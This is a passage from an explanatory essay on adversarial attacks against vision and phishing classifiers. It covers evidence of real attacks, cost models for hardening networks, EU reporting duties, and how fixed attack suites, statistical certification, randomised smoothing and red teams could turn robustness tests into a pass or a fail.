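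It's less clear how much harm these pages did. According to MITRE's record, other parts of the security product caught them. But Draganovic and colleagues report that similar pages from late 2022 did reach users. They showed some of these pages to 126 people without mentioning phishing. Most participants recognised the crude copies, but the best ones deceived most of them, including IT experts.

Phishers have since automated some of this work. The security vendor Push Security's page *Visual obfuscation* describes phishing kits that vary layouts, logos and colours, sometimes with a colour shift too slight for people to notice. Such a shift closely resembles a laboratory adversarial example, but the attacker still doesn't need to calculate it from the detector's network.

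### Why cheap tricks are enough

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and found no incident caused by an adversarial example or a gradient calculation. They attribute this partly to attackers wanting the password or the money and choosing the easiest way to get it. If a blurred logo works, an attacker has little reason to build a substitute network and run PGD on it.

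They also argue that attackers face a whole system, which may be much harder to study than a single model. Facebook's spam filter, one of their case studies, has several layers, and the first ones block attempts to send many queries. Deep learning is used mainly in the last layer, which few messages reach. The filter also delays its response, so a spammer can't easily learn which change helped.

Researchers usually measure the effort behind an attack by the number of queries, which leaves out the attacker's time. In a 2021 contest to fool a phishing detector, the winning team needed only 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution. The third-place team used 608 queries and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks against machine learning from leading security conferences and found only three that gave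 a cost in money.

The title of their paper makes a stronger claim than their conclusion. In their slides, they answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)." The claim has held up so far in the neighbouring field of network intrusion detection, where *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of an intruder using gradients.

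An attacker can search for a weakness without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could make random changes and keep the best ones, instead of calculating which change to make as a researcher would. An illicit advertiser who uploads one version after another does a crude form of this. Whether criminals compute gradients therefore matters less to a developer than whether they can get enough feedback to improve their attempts.

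### When a hardened network is worth its cost

If most attackers use simple tricks, a company may do better to spend its money on something other than a hardened network. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, make this case with a simple cost model. Let A be the ordinary network's accuracy, z the accuracy lost by hardening, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. If a successful attack costs as much as an ordinary mistake and training is free, the two networks break even when

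z = A × p.

Suppose the ordinary network is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks. Hardening is then justified only if it lowers accuracy on clean inputs by at most 0.95 percentage points, to 94.05%. Raff and colleagues add that hardening can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training, which makes it even harder to justify.

The formula is too kind to hardening in one respect, because it treats a hardened network as equally accurate on clean and attacked inputs. It also assumes that both kinds of mistake cost the same, which can make hardening look much worse than it is. Raff and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of a fraudulent loan whose money has already left the country. If R is the hardened network's robust accuracy and a successful attack costs k times as much as an ordinary mistake, hardening pays once

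p > z / (k × R + z).

The table applies this to the two CIFAR-10 networks of the same design compared earlier. Hardening lowered clean accuracy by 2.62 points and raised robust accuracy from zero to 67.73%.

| Cost of a successful attack, compared with an ordinary mistake | Hardening pays if attacks exceed |
|---|---|
| The same | 3.7% of inputs, or 1 in 27 |
| 10 times | 0.39%, or 1 in 260 |
| 100 times | 0.039%, or 1 in 2,600 |

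At a fruit till, a customer who passes off a mango as an onion costs the shop about as much as an honest mix-up, so hardening the network is worthwhile only if more than one item in 27 is an attack. The threshold is much lower for a bank that loses 100 times as much to an impostor as to an ordinary error. These figures leave out training costs and assume that attackers make the small pixel changes the network was hardened against. They are of little use for judging attacks that use heavy noise or a paper mask.

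Raff and colleagues then re-examine eight supposedly real cases, taken mainly from ATLAS. Several were academic demonstrations, and in others the attacker had an easier way to reach the same goal. One case was a printed patch on a hat, meant to stop a camera from recognising the wearer's face. Raff and colleagues object that the patch would draw a guard's attention to the wearer. To prevent the tax fraud, they recommend fingerprints or, preferably, in-person registration with a cryptographic key. These measures would have stopped the animated photos without any change to the network.

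The paper is less dismissive than its title suggests. It rates evasion by an attacker without full access to the model as realistic, although these ratings rest on the researchers' judgment. It also sets out when robustness should be a main concern:

- the organisation is a government body or supplies one;
- a successful attack would bring a large reward, as at a bank;
- other companies build products on the organisation's models;
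- attackers have already stolen data or models from it;
- the product contains the model, and a motivated attacker could extract it.

The last condition covers many vision products, since tills, cars and phones often store their neural networks on the device. Raff and colleagues also expect that if companies improve only their ordinary security, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in. They therefore advise including robustness in long-term plans even where it isn't urgent.

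### How much the missing reports prove

Both papers rely partly on the absence of recorded attacks, which is weak evidence if attacks are unlikely to be noticed and reported. If a shopper gets a checkout system to accept a mango as an onion, for example, the receipt shows an ordinary sale of onions. Even when someone notices an error, its cause may stay unclear, as with the autonomous-vehicle errors in the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues.

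The phishing evidence has a similar gap. Apruzzese and colleagues studied pages that the detector was uncertain about. An optimised page could have lowered the detector's confidence that it was phishing so far that the page passed without entering the queue. Their sample is therefore good evidence that simple tricks are common, but weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are rare. *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, by Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, covers messages that passed every security layer at five companies over ten months, but only those that recipients reported.

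A lack of public reports puts a rough upper limit on how many attacks are likely to have occurred. If each attack independently has a chance q of becoming a public report, the chance of seeing no reports after N attacks is (1 − q)ᴺ, which falls to 5% when N is about 3/q. A lack of reports therefore makes more than about 300 attacks unlikely if q is 1%, or more than about 3,000 if q is 0.1%.

The lack of reports is therefore stronger evidence for some uses than for others. Banks and tax offices investigate large losses, and police may seize the software, so frequent optimised attacks on them would probably have become public by now. For tills, road signs and content filters, the lack of reports is much weaker evidence that such attacks are rare. It also gives little indication of what attackers will do once defenders have blocked the simpler methods.

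Companies could produce better evidence themselves. Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of predictions by hand to put an upper limit on the share that are attacks. If a shop checked 3,000 randomly chosen sales and found no cheap label on expensive fruit, it could be 95% confident that fewer than one sale in 1,000 involved this trick, far below the break-even rate of one in 27.

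### Who has to report an attack

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, generally within 15 days of learning of them and sooner after a death. The Act defines a serious incident by its result:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
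- serious harm to property or the environment.

A student who hides a phone from an exam camera causes none of these, so the provider probably wouldn't have to report even hundreds of successful attempts. Article 73 wouldn't cover the tax fraud because face checks of that kind aren't classed as high-risk, and neither are filters for phishing and pornography. The high-risk rules also don't apply until December 2027.

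Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of products that contain software to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that an attacker is actively exploiting a vulnerability. The Act defines a vulnerability broadly enough that a sticker attack on a till might count. But the duty begins only when the maker has reliable evidence of an attack, and a shop that finds mangoes missing from its stock may blame shoplifters rather than suspect an attack on the till.

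UN Regulation 155 requires carmakers to report to the approval authority at least once a year on what their monitoring has found, including new kinds of cyberattack. The regulation doesn't require anyone to publish those reports, so an authority could have a report of an attack that appears in no public database.

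## Ways to turn an attack test into a pass or a fail

An attack test produces a number, but a regulator or buyer needs a pass or a fail. Four methods could provide that: running a fixed set of attacks, estimating a failure rate from random trials, proving that an attack can't change a prediction, and trying to fool the finished product. The same system could pass one of these tests and fail another.

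### A fixed set of attacks and a minimum score

The simplest rule specifies the pictures, the attack software and its version, the perturbation budget and a minimum robust accuracy. For the fruit till, a laboratory might run AutoAttack on 1,000 pictures with a budget of 4/255 and pass any network that still labels at least 60% of them correctly. A pass is weaker evidence than a fail. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) points out that a pass usually shows only that a specific attack found nothing.

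A regulator could base the minimum score on what existing networks achieve. Of the hardened ImageNet networks that Reznik and colleagues listed, the best scored 62.3% at this budget and the weakest 42.2%, so a minimum of 60% would pass the best and fail the weakest, while a minimum of 40% would pass both. Developers can meet a minimum chosen this way, but it is not based on the harm that the remaining errors would cause.

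The regulator could also base the pass mark on how much harm is tolerable. Suppose an exam board expects 50 students a year to bring a phone with a patterned sticker on it, and will tolerate 10 undetected phones. The exam camera then has to detect at least 80% of the phones. The estimate of 50 is the least reliable part of this calculation, because students would copy a sticker that worked. With 200 attempts, the same tolerance requires a detection rate of 95%.

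Chance also affects the result. With 1,000 pictures, the margin of error on a score of 60% is about three percentage points. A network whose true robust accuracy is exactly 60% passes about half the time if the pass mark is 60%. If the regulator wants 95% confidence that the true figure is at least 60%, it has to require a score of about 62.6%.

Developers can exploit this uncertainty by trying repeatedly. A network with a true robust accuracy of 58% has about a 10% chance of scoring 60% or more on 1,000 randomly chosen pictures. If a developer trains 20 such networks and submits each for a test on fresh pictures, the chance that at least one passes is

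1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

A limit on the number of attempts would prevent this, but it wouldn't stop developers from training against the suite's own attacks. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that a defence usually counters particular attacks, while an attacker needs only one route it leaves open. A developer could therefore raise the till's score without making the till harder to fool with a sticker.

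The regulator could keep the test pictures secret and add new attacks every year. But secrecy makes the result harder for outsiders to check, and each update changes what a pass means.

### A limit on the rate of failure

A tester can draw disturbances at random and estimate how often the system fails, instead of searching for harmful ones. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) builds a two-stage certification procedure on this idea.

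In the first stage, a public authority sets the highest acceptable probability of failure, δ (delta), and the range of disturbances the system has to withstand. The paper compares this to setting a speed limit, where society accepts some accidents in return for mobility. Engineers can't derive the acceptable number of accidents from a car's design, and developers likewise shouldn't choose δ for their own products. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, lets providers set their own thresholds.

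In the second stage, the developer uses two existing statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to calculate an upper limit on the system's failure rate. The tools need only the network's outputs, so an outside laboratory could repeat the test without the developer's code. Levy and Perl illustrate the procedure with the camera network of an automatic emergency braking system:

1. The regulator and the developer adopt a limit from aviation, one failure in a billion hours of operation.
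2. They divide this allowance among three kinds of disturbance (glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise from an ageing sensor) and weight each by how often a car encounters it.
3. The developer samples pictures in which the network correctly detects a pedestrian.
4. RoMA makes many randomly disturbed copies of each picture and records the highest confidence that the network gives to a wrong answer on each copy.
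5. RoMA checks whether these confidences follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, it rescales them and checks again.
6. From the fitted curve, RoMA calculates the probability that a random disturbance would produce a wrong answer.
7. gRoMA averages these probabilities over all the pictures and adds a margin for the limited size of the sample.
8. The network passes if the total is no higher than the limit. If it fails, the developer can retrain it on the disturbance responsible, such as glare from a certain angle, and test it again.

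Invented numbers show how step 2 works. Say that glare affects 10% of driving time, a scratched lens 1%, and sensor noise all of it. Failure limits of 3, 20 and 0.5 in a billion for the three disturbances would use up the whole allowance:

0.1 × 3 + 0.01 × 20 + 1 × 0.5 = 1 in a billion.

Levy and Perl present the case as a proof of concept and report no results from a real braking system. The arithmetic suggests that nobody could complete the test as described. The margin in step 7 comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula for the error of an average. At 99% confidence, the number of pictures needed to shrink that margin to one in a billion is

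ln(100) / (2 × 0.000000001²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸.

At a million pictures a second, that would take about 73,000 years. The case also compares a limit per hour of driving with a failure rate per disturbed picture, although a car's camera takes many pictures an hour.

### The arithmetic of 29,956 trials

A more modest limit is within reach. Suppose the authority requires a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. In each trial, the tester draws a new picture and a new disturbance at random. If the true failure rate were 1 in 10,000, the chance of getting through n trials without a failure would be 0.9999ⁿ. The tester needs this chance to be no more than 5%, so

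n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956.

A network passes if it completes 29,956 trials without a failure. If the plan allowed one failure, the tester would need about 47,400 trials. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 150 million trials for the same claim, because it has to hold for many kinds of data and does not use the fact that failures are rare.

RoMA fits a curve so that it needs fewer copies. With 1,000 disturbed copies, a tester can extend the curve to estimate the probability of an error too rare to have appeared among them. This works only if the curve has the right shape far from the centre, where there are few or no data. Levy and Perl report that in tests on small aviation networks of 300 neurons, RoMA's estimates differed from the exact probabilities by less than 1% and took under 16 minutes. In a related test on text, they differed by up to 0.17 percentage points. An error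 of that size is small enough for many purposes, but it is 1.7 million times as large as a limit of one in a billion.

If the confidences don't follow a bell curve even after rescaling, the developer can narrow the range of disturbances until they do, or test every case in a small enough range. Narrowing the range makes the certificate valid but less useful. For example, a braking system that passed only for mild glare would need a warning or a fallback for low winter sun.

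A pass on Levy and Perl's test is evidence only about accidental failures, because they exclude malicious attacks from its scope. They also acknowledge that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, so the test can certify an unsafe system.

### Why an attacker finds what random trials miss

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) explains how a network can pass many random trials and still have an error close to every picture. The paper measures the distance between two pictures by squaring the difference in each colour value, adding up the squares and taking the square root. Colour values run from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright).

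Imagine all possible versions of one thumbnail as points in a space, and suppose that a flat boundary separates those the network labels correctly from those it gets wrong. If random noise with standard deviation σ (sigma) in each colour value causes errors at a rate μ (mu), the distance to the nearest error is

d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal curve's cumulative probability. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33.

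For a thumbnail with 3,072 colour values and noise of σ = 0.1, a typical noisy copy is at a distance of 5.54 from the original. The nearest image that the network misclassifies is much closer, even for networks that rarely misclassify noisy copies.

| Failure rate in random noise | Distance to the nearest error | How much closer than typical noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 | 24 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.37 | 15 times |
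| 1 in a billion | 0.60 | 9 times |

Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can cause an error. Random noise spreads over 3,072 directions, so this part is usually about 0.1. To cross a boundary 0.37 away, it has to be 3.7 times its usual size, which happens once in 10,000 trials. An attacker uses the gradient to find the right direction and puts the whole change into it. A change of 0.37 spread evenly over the thumbnail alters each colour value by less than two brightness steps, while the random noise typically altered each value by about 25.

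Real networks don't have flat boundaries, but Ford and colleagues found that several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks came close to the formula's predictions. In one example, an ImageNet network looked at copies of a panda photograph with random noise added and mistook 0.1% of them for a miniature poodle. The typical noisy copy was at a distance of 31.4 from the original, but an attack found a version at a distance of 0.189, more than 160 times closer, that the network also took for a poodle.

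Tightening the limit on the failure rate therefore gives little protection against attackers. Lowering it from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a billion requires 100,000 times as many trials without a failure, but in the flat case the distance to the nearest error grows only from 0.37 to 0.60.

### Randomised smoothing

A developer can also use the link between noise and distance for defence. Cohen and colleagues did this with randomised smoothing, which turns an ordinary network into one with a mathematical guarantee:

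1. Make many copies of the picture and add different random noise, with standard deviation σ, to each.
2. Let the network label every copy.
3. Return the most common label.

The guarantee applies to this vote, so the product has to use the vote in place of the network's answer to the original picture. Let pA be the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the most common label, and pB the probability of the runner-up. No change to the picture smaller than the radius

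R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can alter the outcome of the vote. If σ is 0.5, pA is 0.99 and pB is 0.01, then

R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16.

To see why this works, suppose an attacker moves the picture of a mango by a distance of 1.0. All the noisy copies move with it, and some cross the boundary into "onion". The most damaging boundary is a flat one at right angles to the move. Even then, "mango" keeps a share of

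Φ(2.326 − 1.0 / 0.5) ≈ 63%

of the votes, where Φ is the normal curve's cumulative probability. Its share falls to 50% only when the attacker reaches 1.16. The proof makes no assumptions about the network, so it covers every attack within the radius, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. A developer can't pass by preparing for particular attacks, as with a fixed suite.

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a large network, so the tester estimates it. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each picture and allowed a 0.1% chance that a stated radius was too large. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet picture on a graphics card of the time. The number of copies also limits the radius the tester can certify. With 100,000 copies and σ = 0.5, the limit is about 1.9, even if every copy receives the same label.

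To get a pass or a fail, the tester counts the test pictures that the vote labels correctly and that have at least the required radius. Their share of all test pictures is the certified accuracy. The table gives Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results.

| Required radius | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy of the same smoothed network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

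The first of these networks would pass a rule that required 45% at a radius of 0.5. More noise allows larger radii but makes ordinary pictures harder to recognise, so a buyer who wants a larger guarantee has to accept more everyday mistakes.

The finished product can use fewer copies than the test because it only has to find the winning label, not the radius. With 100 copies, each answer took 0.15 seconds, but the vote was too close to call on 12% of ordinary pictures. With 10,000 copies, this fell to 1%. An attacker can also force such abstentions. At the till, each abstention might bring the attendant over, which would stop the shopper but also delay the queue.

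### Certificates without noisy copies

Some networks come with a guarantee that needs no sampling. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, describe networks whose layers limit how much any change in the input can alter the scores. If moving the picture by a distance of 1 can move the list of scores by at most L, the certified radius is

R = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 × L).

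With L = 1 and scores of 3.0 for "mango" and 1.6 for "onion", the radius is about 0.99. Calculating it takes one pass through the network, and the result is certain, whereas smoothing leaves a small chance of error.

These networks still do poorly on large pictures. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built one with two billion parameters. Its clean accuracy on ImageNet was 41.0%, and its certified accuracy at a radius of 1 was 22.4%. That was eight percentage points better than earlier networks of this type, but well below the 37% that Cohen and colleagues reached with smoothing in 2019. A version trained for the much smaller radius of 36/255, or 0.14, reached a certified accuracy of 41.2% at that radius.

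### How a certificate can mislead

A radius of 1.16 covers little of what the shopper can do. A 32-by-32-pixel sticker that changes every colour value beneath it by 200 brightness steps moves the picture a distance of about 43, or 37 times the radius.

The guarantee also covers less than the usual attack budget. To convert the radius into a cap on the change to each colour value, a tester divides it by the square root of the number of values. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a radius of 1.16 guarantees the label only for changes of up to about three quarters of a brightness step. Covering the usual budget of four steps would require a radius of 6.1. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), converting radii from smoothing in this way can produce state-of-the-art guarantees for such caps, so the gap isn't just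 the result of a poor method. A buyer shouldn't compare certified accuracy at a radius of 1 with robust accuracy at 4/255, because the scores come from different tests.

Cullen and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a certificate measures the distance to the nearest change of label, not to the nearest attack. If a shopper has already made the vote come out as "onion" for a mango, the till can calculate a radius around that wrong answer too. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses the size of this radius to measure how strong an attack is. Brau and colleagues likewise write that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a useless classifier that gives every picture the same label with 75% of the votes. Every prediction gets a certificate, and with σ = 0.5 its radius would be about 0.34.

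This objection matters more after the system is sold than before. In a laboratory, the tester knows which pictures show mangoes and counts a certificate only when the classifier's label is right, so the useless classifier would get a low score. The till in a shop has no correct label to check against, so a green "certified" light beside each item would mislead the attendant, even if the laboratory score was accurate.

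Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers. A published radius shows them where an attack can't succeed, so they can search elsewhere. A developer can avoid most of this problem by keeping the radii for individual pictures private.

Their larger concern is "security theater", in which a company advertises a guarantee, customers take it for general protection, and the company neglects its other defences. They acknowledge the view that a partial guarantee is still an improvement, but expect the word "guarantee" to do more harm than the mathematics does good. They give no measurements of how buyers react, so this is a prediction. A regulator could reduce the risk by requiring the certificate to state the radius, the kind of change it covers, and a familiar attack it doesn't cover, such as a sticker.

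### Scenario tests of the complete product

In a scenario test, the tester sets up a scene, adds an attack and records how the whole product responds.

The protocol that Gupta and Passerone outline for vehicle vision is a detailed proposal of this kind. It starts from sudden events on the road, such as a partly hidden pedestrian crossing, an ambulance approaching with its lights on, or an abrupt change in the weather. Gupta and Passerone suggest existing collections of driving data for measuring detection and tracking, and simulators such as CARLA for scenes in which the car's reactions change what happens next. The tester would write down in advance:

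- the vision system under test and how its developer trained it;
- each disturbance or attack, its severity and the random settings, so that others can repeat the run;
- what the attacker knows, can access and can change;
- the defences and backup systems that are active;
- the number of trials and the method for estimating uncertainty.

The results would include detection accuracy, the attack success rate, the collision rate, the time left before a collision, and how often the car brakes hard, leaves its lane or needs someone to intervene. Gupta and Passerone recommend reporting how performance falls as conditions get worse, instead of a single score. They also include the delay each defence adds, since a car that recognises a pedestrian correctly but late may still hit them.

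Suppose a tester runs the pedestrian crossing test 100 times with the dummy in a plain coat and 100 times with it wearing a printed pattern. The car never hits the dummy, but with the pattern it starts braking an average of 0.9 seconds before it would have hit, down from 1.7 seconds with the plain coat. A test that counted only collisions would miss this delay, which could be fatal on a wet road.

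Gupta and Passerone haven't run the protocol, and it has no pass mark. An authority could adopt a limit on collisions, but showing that collisions are rare would again require many trials. On a track, 59 runs without a collision are enough to claim a collision rate below 5% with 95% confidence, and a rate below 1% takes 299. A simulator can run thousands of scenes overnight, though its results depend on how well it reproduces paint, headlights and the camera's processing. A sensible plan would use the simulator to look for dangerous scenes and the track to check the worst of them.

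A car that ignores a standard coat pattern might still be fooled by one designed for its own network, so the choice of attacks can make a test result misleading. Gupta and Passerone's comparison of attacks on vehicles helps testers decide which to run first. They consider the camera's view the most exposed part of the system, because patches, printed signs and lamps are cheap, work without access to the car's computer and can be reused in other places. A test plan that covered hacked software updates but left out printed signs would therefore start with attacks that are harder to carry out.

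### Expert red teams

An independent red team can fill some of these gaps with attacks tailored to the product. To turn the team's work into a pass or a fail, the rule has to specify its resources. For the till, the rule might allow two specialists ten working days, €5,000 for materials and a copy of the network. The product would fail if they found a sticker that made the till identify more than two out of 20 mangoes as onions. The rule could also require the team to record how long the first success took, since an attack that takes nine days to find is less worrying than one that takes an hour.

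A pass then means that this team failed to break the product with the resources it had. It provides no failure rate and may depend more on the team than on the product. A developer who could choose the team would have a reason to pick a weak one. An organiser could check for this by including a till with a known weakness among the products under test. If the team missed that weakness, its failure to break the other tills would be weak evidence that they were secure.

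Two teams working separately can also give a rough idea of how much they have missed. Suppose the first finds 12 flaws, the second finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it may have found half of all flaws, which puts the total at

12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

The teams found 16 different flaws between them, so about four remain. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. Here the estimate is probably too low, because both teams tend to miss difficult flaws.

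A red team's successful attacks are easier to standardise than the process of finding them. A laboratory can add each attack to a fixed test suite and check that later versions of the product resist it.

### The four methods compared

| Method | What the tester runs | Number that decides | What a pass supports | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attack suite | Named attacks on a set of pictures | Robust accuracy | These attacks rarely succeed at this budget | Developers tune the network to the suite |
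| Statistical certification | Random disturbances of a chosen kind | Upper limit on the failure rate | Accidental failures of this kind are rare | An attacker searches for the rare failure |
| Mathematical certificate | A vote over noisy copies, or a network with limited sensitivity | Certified accuracy at a given radius | No change within the radius alters a certified label, apart from a small sampling risk with smoothing | Stickers fall far outside the radius, and buyers may assume wider protection |
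| Scenario and red-team tests | Attempts to fool the complete product | Collisions, wrong charges or successful attacks | The product withstood these scenes and these attackers | The simulator is unrealistic, or the attackers are weak |

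## Should a standard test be compulsory before sale?

A regulator could publish any of these tests and let developers ignore it. A compulsory test would go further, because nobody could sell a product until it had passed. The argument for one has four premises:

1. Attackers can make vision products fail at a realistic cost.
2. Developers left alone don't test or disclose enough.
3. A common test would separate safer products from less safe ones.
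4. Requiring the test would prevent more harm than it costs, compared with other measures.

All four have to hold for the same product. Evidence that criminals fool face checks, for instance, doesn't justify a test for fruit tills.

### The attacker's budget

Some products are easy to attack, as the printed masks in Wenzhou and the blurred logos on phishing pages showed. The main objection to the first premise is that such tricks have little in common with the optimised changes used in most robustness tests. Raff and colleagues argue that real attackers usually have easier methods than these changes, and 28 of the 30 sticker attacks that Wang and colleagues tried on commercial cars never worked.

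This is a good reason to choose a different test, but a poor reason to have none. A laboratory can show a product paper masks and blurred logos as well as optimised patterns. Optimised attacks can also become cheap through reuse. If a sticker costs C to design, works with probability p and earns g each time it works, the designer breaks even after

C / (p × g)

attempts. With invented figures of €500, 50% and €2 for the till, that takes 500 attempts, or almost ten years of weekly shopping. But if the designer posts the pattern online, everyone else pays only for the printing, and it may work in every shop with the same till. A fraudster who can take €5,000 from a bank account recovers the same €500 after two attempts on average, even if only one in 20 succeeds.

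The first premise is therefore sound for face checks and content filters. It is weakest for stickers meant to hide road signs from cars.

### Why buyers don't get the security they would pay for

The usual argument for the second premise is that security is subject to market failure, meaning that buyers and sellers who follow their own interests leave out security measures worth more than they cost. This failure has two causes, which call for different remedies.

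One cause is that buyers can't see robustness. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970 for used cars, where sellers know which cars are bad and buyers don't. Suppose hardening a till costs its maker €100 and saves the shop €300 in fraud, but shops can't tell which tills are hardened. If half are, a till saves a shop €150 on average, so shops will pay up to €150 extra for any till. A maker that skips the hardening gets the same price and saves €100. Every maker therefore has a reason to skip it, and once they all do, shops stop paying extra, even though hardening would have produced a net gain of €200 per till.

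In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) apply Akerlof's argument to AI in general. They add that honesty can cost a company money, because a developer that documents its product's weaknesses gives regulators, plaintiffs and competitors a list of them, while a rival that publishes little avoids this. They also cite a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good. The paper, from the Digital Trust Council, argues for independent certification, and the survey covers investors rather than companies that buy cameras. But *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (2020) had already described the same lack of information among buyers of computer hardware.

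A shop could buy one till and test it by attacking it. *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation* (2018) distinguishes information that buyers can't get from information that is hard to get. Its example of the second kind is diesel cars whose makers designed them to pass emissions tests. Buyers and government agencies had the cars and could have found the true emissions by testing them differently. Shops are in a similar position. If an attack test costs €20,000 and 1,000 shops each run it, they spend €20 million on information that one shared test could supply for €20 a shop.

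The other cause is that people outside the sale bear part of the harm. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, or when it falls on third parties. Suppose repairing a car's sign reader would cost €3 million and prevent €10 million of harm, €8 million of it to cyclists and other road users. The manufacturer and its customers would avoid only €2 million of harm, so they would have no financial reason to make the repair, even if everyone knew about the fault.

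Publishing test scores can therefore help with the first cause but does much less about the second. An experiment in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) supports publication. Participants chose whether to rely on AI systems of uncertain quality, and relied on them too much when bad systems were common. Even partial information helped them avoid the bad ones. Published scores might likewise help a shop choose a till, since the shop bears most of the loss from a bad one, but they do much less to protect a cyclist from a car that someone else chose.

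### Competition as a substitute for regulation

Competition might give companies enough reason to invest without a law. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, examines this with a mathematical model of one company that supplies a language model to several competing firms. The supplier first decides how much to spend on safety training, then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms can add their own safety training before they compete for customers. Each firm's cost per unit of output is

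a + b / nᵝ,

where n is the effective amount of safety training data, b measures how much accidents cost the firm, and β (beta) how quickly training reduces them. If β is 0.5, halving the cost of accidents takes four times as much data.

Tsoy finds that competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals, which benefits the firm more than the industry as a whole. This is the best theoretical objection to the second premise, at least for firms that sell finished products.

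The supplier, however, may invest too little because it receives only part of the benefit. Suppose a hardened vision network would be worth €100,000 to each of five till makers, and the supplier could negotiate half of that value in fees. It would earn €250,000, so it wouldn't do the work if hardening cost €300,000, even though the total benefit would be €500,000. This matters for vision products because many developers start from somebody else's network.

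The result for competing firms in Tsoy's model also depends on accidents harming the firms themselves, through lost reputation or penalties. A till maker might lose customers if shops noticed the missing mangoes, but an attack that nobody notices does it no such harm. The model also covers less serious errors that more training data can reduce, but an attacker who studies the product may find new ones. The model is therefore weak evidence that competition will protect a cyclist from a misread sign.

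There is little direct evidence of what developers do. The interviews that found little preparation for attacks are several years old, and newer surveys cover AI security in general. In some markets, buyers have obtained tests without a law requiring them. Banks ask for fake-face tests, and Papakonstantinou and colleagues describe how large customers made SOC 2, a voluntary audit of data security, a condition of doing business. These are large buyers who would suffer from a failure themselves and can refuse to buy, whereas a small school choosing an exam camera has less influence.

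### Two cameras and a speed limit sign

The third premise depends on the choice of test. Consider two car cameras that read speed limit signs. Camera A's network has a robust accuracy of 60% against small pixel changes, but a sticker fools it. Camera B's network scores 5%, but its system compares each sign with a map and follows the map if the two disagree. A rule requiring 50% robust accuracy would approve Camera A and reject Camera B.

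Now suppose vandals put stickers on 1,000 signs. The sticker fools both networks 90% of the time, and the map shows the correct limit for 95% of the signs. Camera A gets 900 signs wrong. If Camera B keeps its own reading where the map has no limit, it gets 45 wrong. Camera B therefore makes one-twentieth as many errors under this attack, despite its much lower score.

Camera B's advantage disappears if the attacker chooses which signs to put stickers on. Temporary limits at roadworks may not be on the map, and an attacker who targets only unmapped signs fools Camera B 90% of the time, the same rate as Camera A. An average over all signs would hide this, so a tester would have to report results for unmapped signs separately, much as laboratories that test face checks report results for each type of fake.

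The example shows why a pixel score shouldn't be the pass mark for a car. Papakonstantinou and colleagues make the same criticism of AI assessment in general, saying it measures models when trust depends on the system and how people use it. A test could instead have both complete systems drive past stickered signs, including some missing from the map. A pixel score may still help Camera B's developer compare two networks for use with the same map.

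Even if the test covered the complete system, we would not fully know whether products with better scores suffer fewer successful attacks. None of the studies described so far followed products into use to find out.

### Different uses, new attacks and developers who train for the test

Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of medical image classifiers to show how hard it is to write one test for many uses. In the first, researchers tested a classifier that detects kidney cancer in tissue slides against six attacks at three strengths each, because somebody might plausibly manipulate images in a digital pathology workflow. In the second, researchers trained a network to detect signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American X-rays, because they were concerned about differences between patients. Both studies used the same kind of neural network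 and the same accuracy measure, but neither test could have replaced the other.

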